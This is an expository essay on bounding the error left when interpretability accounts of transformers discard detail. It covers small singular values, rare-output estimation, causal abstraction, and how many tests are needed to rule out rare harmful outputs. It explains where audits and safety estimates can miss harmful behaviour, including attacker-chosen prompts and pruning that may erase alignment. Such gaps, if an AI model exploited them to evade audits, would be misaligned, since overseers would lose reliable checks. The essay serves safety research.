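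Given all the activations at one layer of a transformer, an analyst can predict the later layers without knowing the earlier ones, but this discards nothing from the layer itself. If the analyst drops part of those activations, the next layer's heads and neurons still take that part as input and can mix it with everything else, and there is no distance over which its effect has to fade.

### Small variance and small effect

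Without locality, analysts often discard whatever varies least. Suppose $z$ has variance 1, $u$ has variance 0.001, the two are independent, and the output is

$$X = z + 100\,u$$

The standard deviation of $u$ is only 0.032, but it contributes 3.2 to the standard deviation of the output, while $z$ contributes 1. An analyst using principal component analysis would keep $z$, which has 99.9% of the variance in the activations, and discard $u$, which causes 91% of the variance in the output.

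A bound needs the sensitivity of the output as well as the range of the discarded variable. If a unit change in $u$ moves the output by at most $L$, then

$$|X(z,u)-X(z,u')| \le L\,|u-u'|$$

Here $L$ is 100, so a tolerance of 0.1 confines $u$ to an interval of width 0.001, about thirty times narrower than its standard deviation. For a deep network, multiplying the largest amplification at each layer gives a valid $L$, but it can be too large to be useful. With 40 layers whose largest amplification is 1.5, $L$ is about 11 million, even if most changes shrink as they pass through the network.

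Average errors are much easier to measure than worst-case errors, but they give a weaker guarantee. Suppose that dropping some detail changes an observable by 0.01 in root mean square over typical inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, the change exceeds 1 on at most one input in 10,000. For a model that handles a billion queries a day, that allows up to 100,000 such changes daily, and the bound is no longer guaranteed if users start sending different kinds of inputs. A worst-case bound would cover every allowed setting of the discarded variables, however rare.

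### Dangerously irrelevant variables

The standard example of a dangerously irrelevant variable comes from a magnet in more than four dimensions. Near the critical temperature, its free energy depends on the magnetization $m$ approximately as

$$f(m) = \tfrac12\,r\,m^2 + \tfrac14\,u\,m^4$$

where $r$ is negative below the critical temperature. The coupling $u$ is irrelevant, and in five dimensions it halves each time the unit of length doubles. But minimizing $f$ gives $m^2 = -r/u$, which grows without limit as $u$ shrinks. For $r = -0.01$:

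| $u$ | Magnetization, $\sqrt{-r/u}$ | Specific heat, up to a constant, $1/(2u)$ | Susceptibility, $-1/(2r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 5,000 | 50 |

At $u=0$ the free energy has no minimum. *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension* (2022) credits Michael Fisher with noticing the problem. *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (2024) explains that $u$ is dangerous for the free energy but not for the susceptibility. A physicist who checked the approximation $u=0$ only against the susceptibility would therefore find no error.

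Whether a discarded detail matters can also depend on the size of the sample. Lou, Sandvik and Balents (2007), in *Emergence of U(1) symmetry in the 3D XY model with Zq anisotropy*, studied a magnet whose spins can point anywhere in a plane but slightly prefer a few directions. This preference is irrelevant at the critical point. Below the critical temperature, it has no visible effect in samples smaller than a certain length, but in larger samples the magnetization settles on one of the preferred directions. A discarded feature in a language model might similarly affect only conversations longer than any in the test set.

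### Small singular values in transformers

In transformers, for example, small singular values can matter. A *singular value* measures how strongly a weight matrix amplifies inputs along one direction. The singular values of a large random matrix fall within a known range, so an analyst might treat values inside this range as noise and keep only the larger ones. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B and found that some trained matrices also had singular values below the random range, with directions that lined up with patterns in the activations.

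Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices by size and deleted one tenth at a time from every matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth always did substantial damage. In the two MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth hurt the model's predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle, so the directions with the smallest singular values were not the safest to discard.

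The researchers fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning relies on small singular values, and warn that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment, although they didn't test alignment itself. The comparison doesn't show that these values were unimportant before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning had a chance to repair the damage from the earlier deletion. In Pythia, they mattered without any fine-tuning. For an auditor, who examines a finished model, the relevant BERT result is the sharp drop in accuracy when the values were deleted after fine-tuning.

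A smaller experiment bears on the conjecture that a trained network has a nearly Gaussian background. The researchers trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights, and it reached 46% accuracy. Deleting singular values that made up 80% of the total in those layers reduced its accuracy to chance. The same deletion in a fully trained network lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%. Weights that are statistically indistinguishable from noise can therefore still carry signals that later layers need.

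### Estimating rare outputs

Another approach keeps the whole network and estimates how often it produces a particular rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* for transformers with one, two and four layers. Given a precisely specified distribution of inputs, they estimated the probability that a chosen token would be the model's top prediction, using tokens for which the true probability was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

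One of their methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. Another splits each activation vector into a part that makes the token more likely and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so rare cases can appear without a search. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

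Recombination works only if the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the method only makes them uncorrelated, and found that it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, which is worse for safety than an overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, eight stages with a probability of one in ten each give $10^{-8}$. This method was less biased than recombination, but it relies on a fitted model of how activations are distributed.

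The closest result to a proved bound on discarded detail is for random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) summarize each layer's activations by their *cumulants*. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from Gaussian statistics. The method drops cumulants above order $K$ (apart from one extra number when $K$ is odd) and calculates each layer's summary from the previous one, without running any inputs through the network. For $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed depth, the estimate's mean squared error is of order $1/n^K$.

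Even here, dropping the wrong terms is easy. Terms in which the same neuron appears more than once don't shrink as the network gets wider, and without corrections for these terms, widening the network no longer reduced the error. With the corrections, the method estimated the probabilities of rare events, around two in a million, to within 30% in networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples.

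This scheme's coarse description predicts itself, and its error rate is known. But the proof covers random weights, Gaussian inputs and polynomial activation functions, and the error is an average over networks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge they have no good guarantees for trained networks. They suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, which resembles the PIBBSS researchers' picture of a few circuits on a noisy background. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual aim as training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small.

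For larger models, researchers rely on sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. To use fewer samples, the researchers sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted the results. They could then estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. These estimates aren't upper bounds, because the unsafe version may rarely produce some harmful answers that the original can give.

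Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A coarse description that keeps a request's meaning but discards its wording may therefore miss large differences in risk.

Other methods have similar limits. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from their tests to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consume excessive resources. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the probabilities apply to a distribution of prompts that their method constructs. Even checking such estimates takes many samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation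 in Language Models* (2026), a reference probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$ for toxic stories comes from about 13 cases in a million samples.

### Testing a coarse account by intervention

*Causal abstraction* asks directly whether a simple account matches a network's internal workings. In the version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop in *Causal Abstraction*, an analyst proposes a high-level algorithm $H$ for a network $L$, with a map $\tau$ from the network's states to the algorithm's. The account is exact if, for every intervention $I$ in a chosen set,

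$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that result from an intervention, and $\omega(I)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then intervening.

Analysts usually test this by swapping values between inputs. For the circuit that closes quotation marks, they could copy the signal for a double mark into a run where the text has a single mark, and check whether the network then closes the string with a double mark. The algorithm's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps whose results it predicts correctly.

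This framework includes operations that resemble coarse-graining. An analyst can ignore variables, merge them or merge their values, and can also stack exact abstractions. But the analyst has to propose each level rather than generate it from the previous one by repeating a rule. Greenspan and colleagues argue that renormalization would add a scale, a flow between levels and bounds on the error.

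High accuracy on swaps doesn't bound the effect of discarded detail. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that even a perfect score doesn't certify an abstraction, and that existing methods mostly don't test whether the omitted variables are inert. One can define the error as the largest over all interventions, but a finite set of tests may miss the intervention that produces it. The map $\tau$ also needs restrictions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network matches any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily complex.

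*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) offers a certificate that connects the two kinds of error. Suppose the network's top answer leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in raw score under every intervention, and simplification changes the scores by a mean square of $D_2$. The simplified model then gives a different answer in at most a fraction $4D_2/\gamma^2$ of cases. For a lead of 2 and a root-mean-square change of 0.1, the bound is 1%. The bound is still probabilistic, and it fails where two answers are nearly tied.

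### What a bound would mean for rare harm

None of these researchers has proved or measured a worst-case bound on the effect of discarded detail in a trained language model. They have measured the average damage from deleting parts of models and estimated how often rare outputs occur, but neither result bounds how much the omitted detail could change the output on an untested input.

The usefulness of a bound would depend on whether it limits relative or absolute error. Suppose a coarse description gives a harmful response a probability of $10^{-9}$, and the discarded detail can change that probability by at most a factor of ten. A model answering a billion queries a day would then produce at most about ten harmful responses a day. If the bound instead allowed the probability to change by up to 0.001, the model could produce about a million a day.

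Matching the first bound by testing alone would take a very large sample. If $N$ independent tests produce no failures, an analyst can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. Showing that the rate is below $10^{-8}$ takes about 300 million tests, and the result holds only for inputs drawn in the same way.

A valid bound would let an auditor search a much smaller description of the model for any effect larger than $\varepsilon$. The model could still be unsafe, because the coarse variables could themselves produce the harmful behaviour. The allowed range of the discarded variables would also have to include any values an attacker could cause, since a carefully chosen prompt can push activations far beyond their values on ordinary text.
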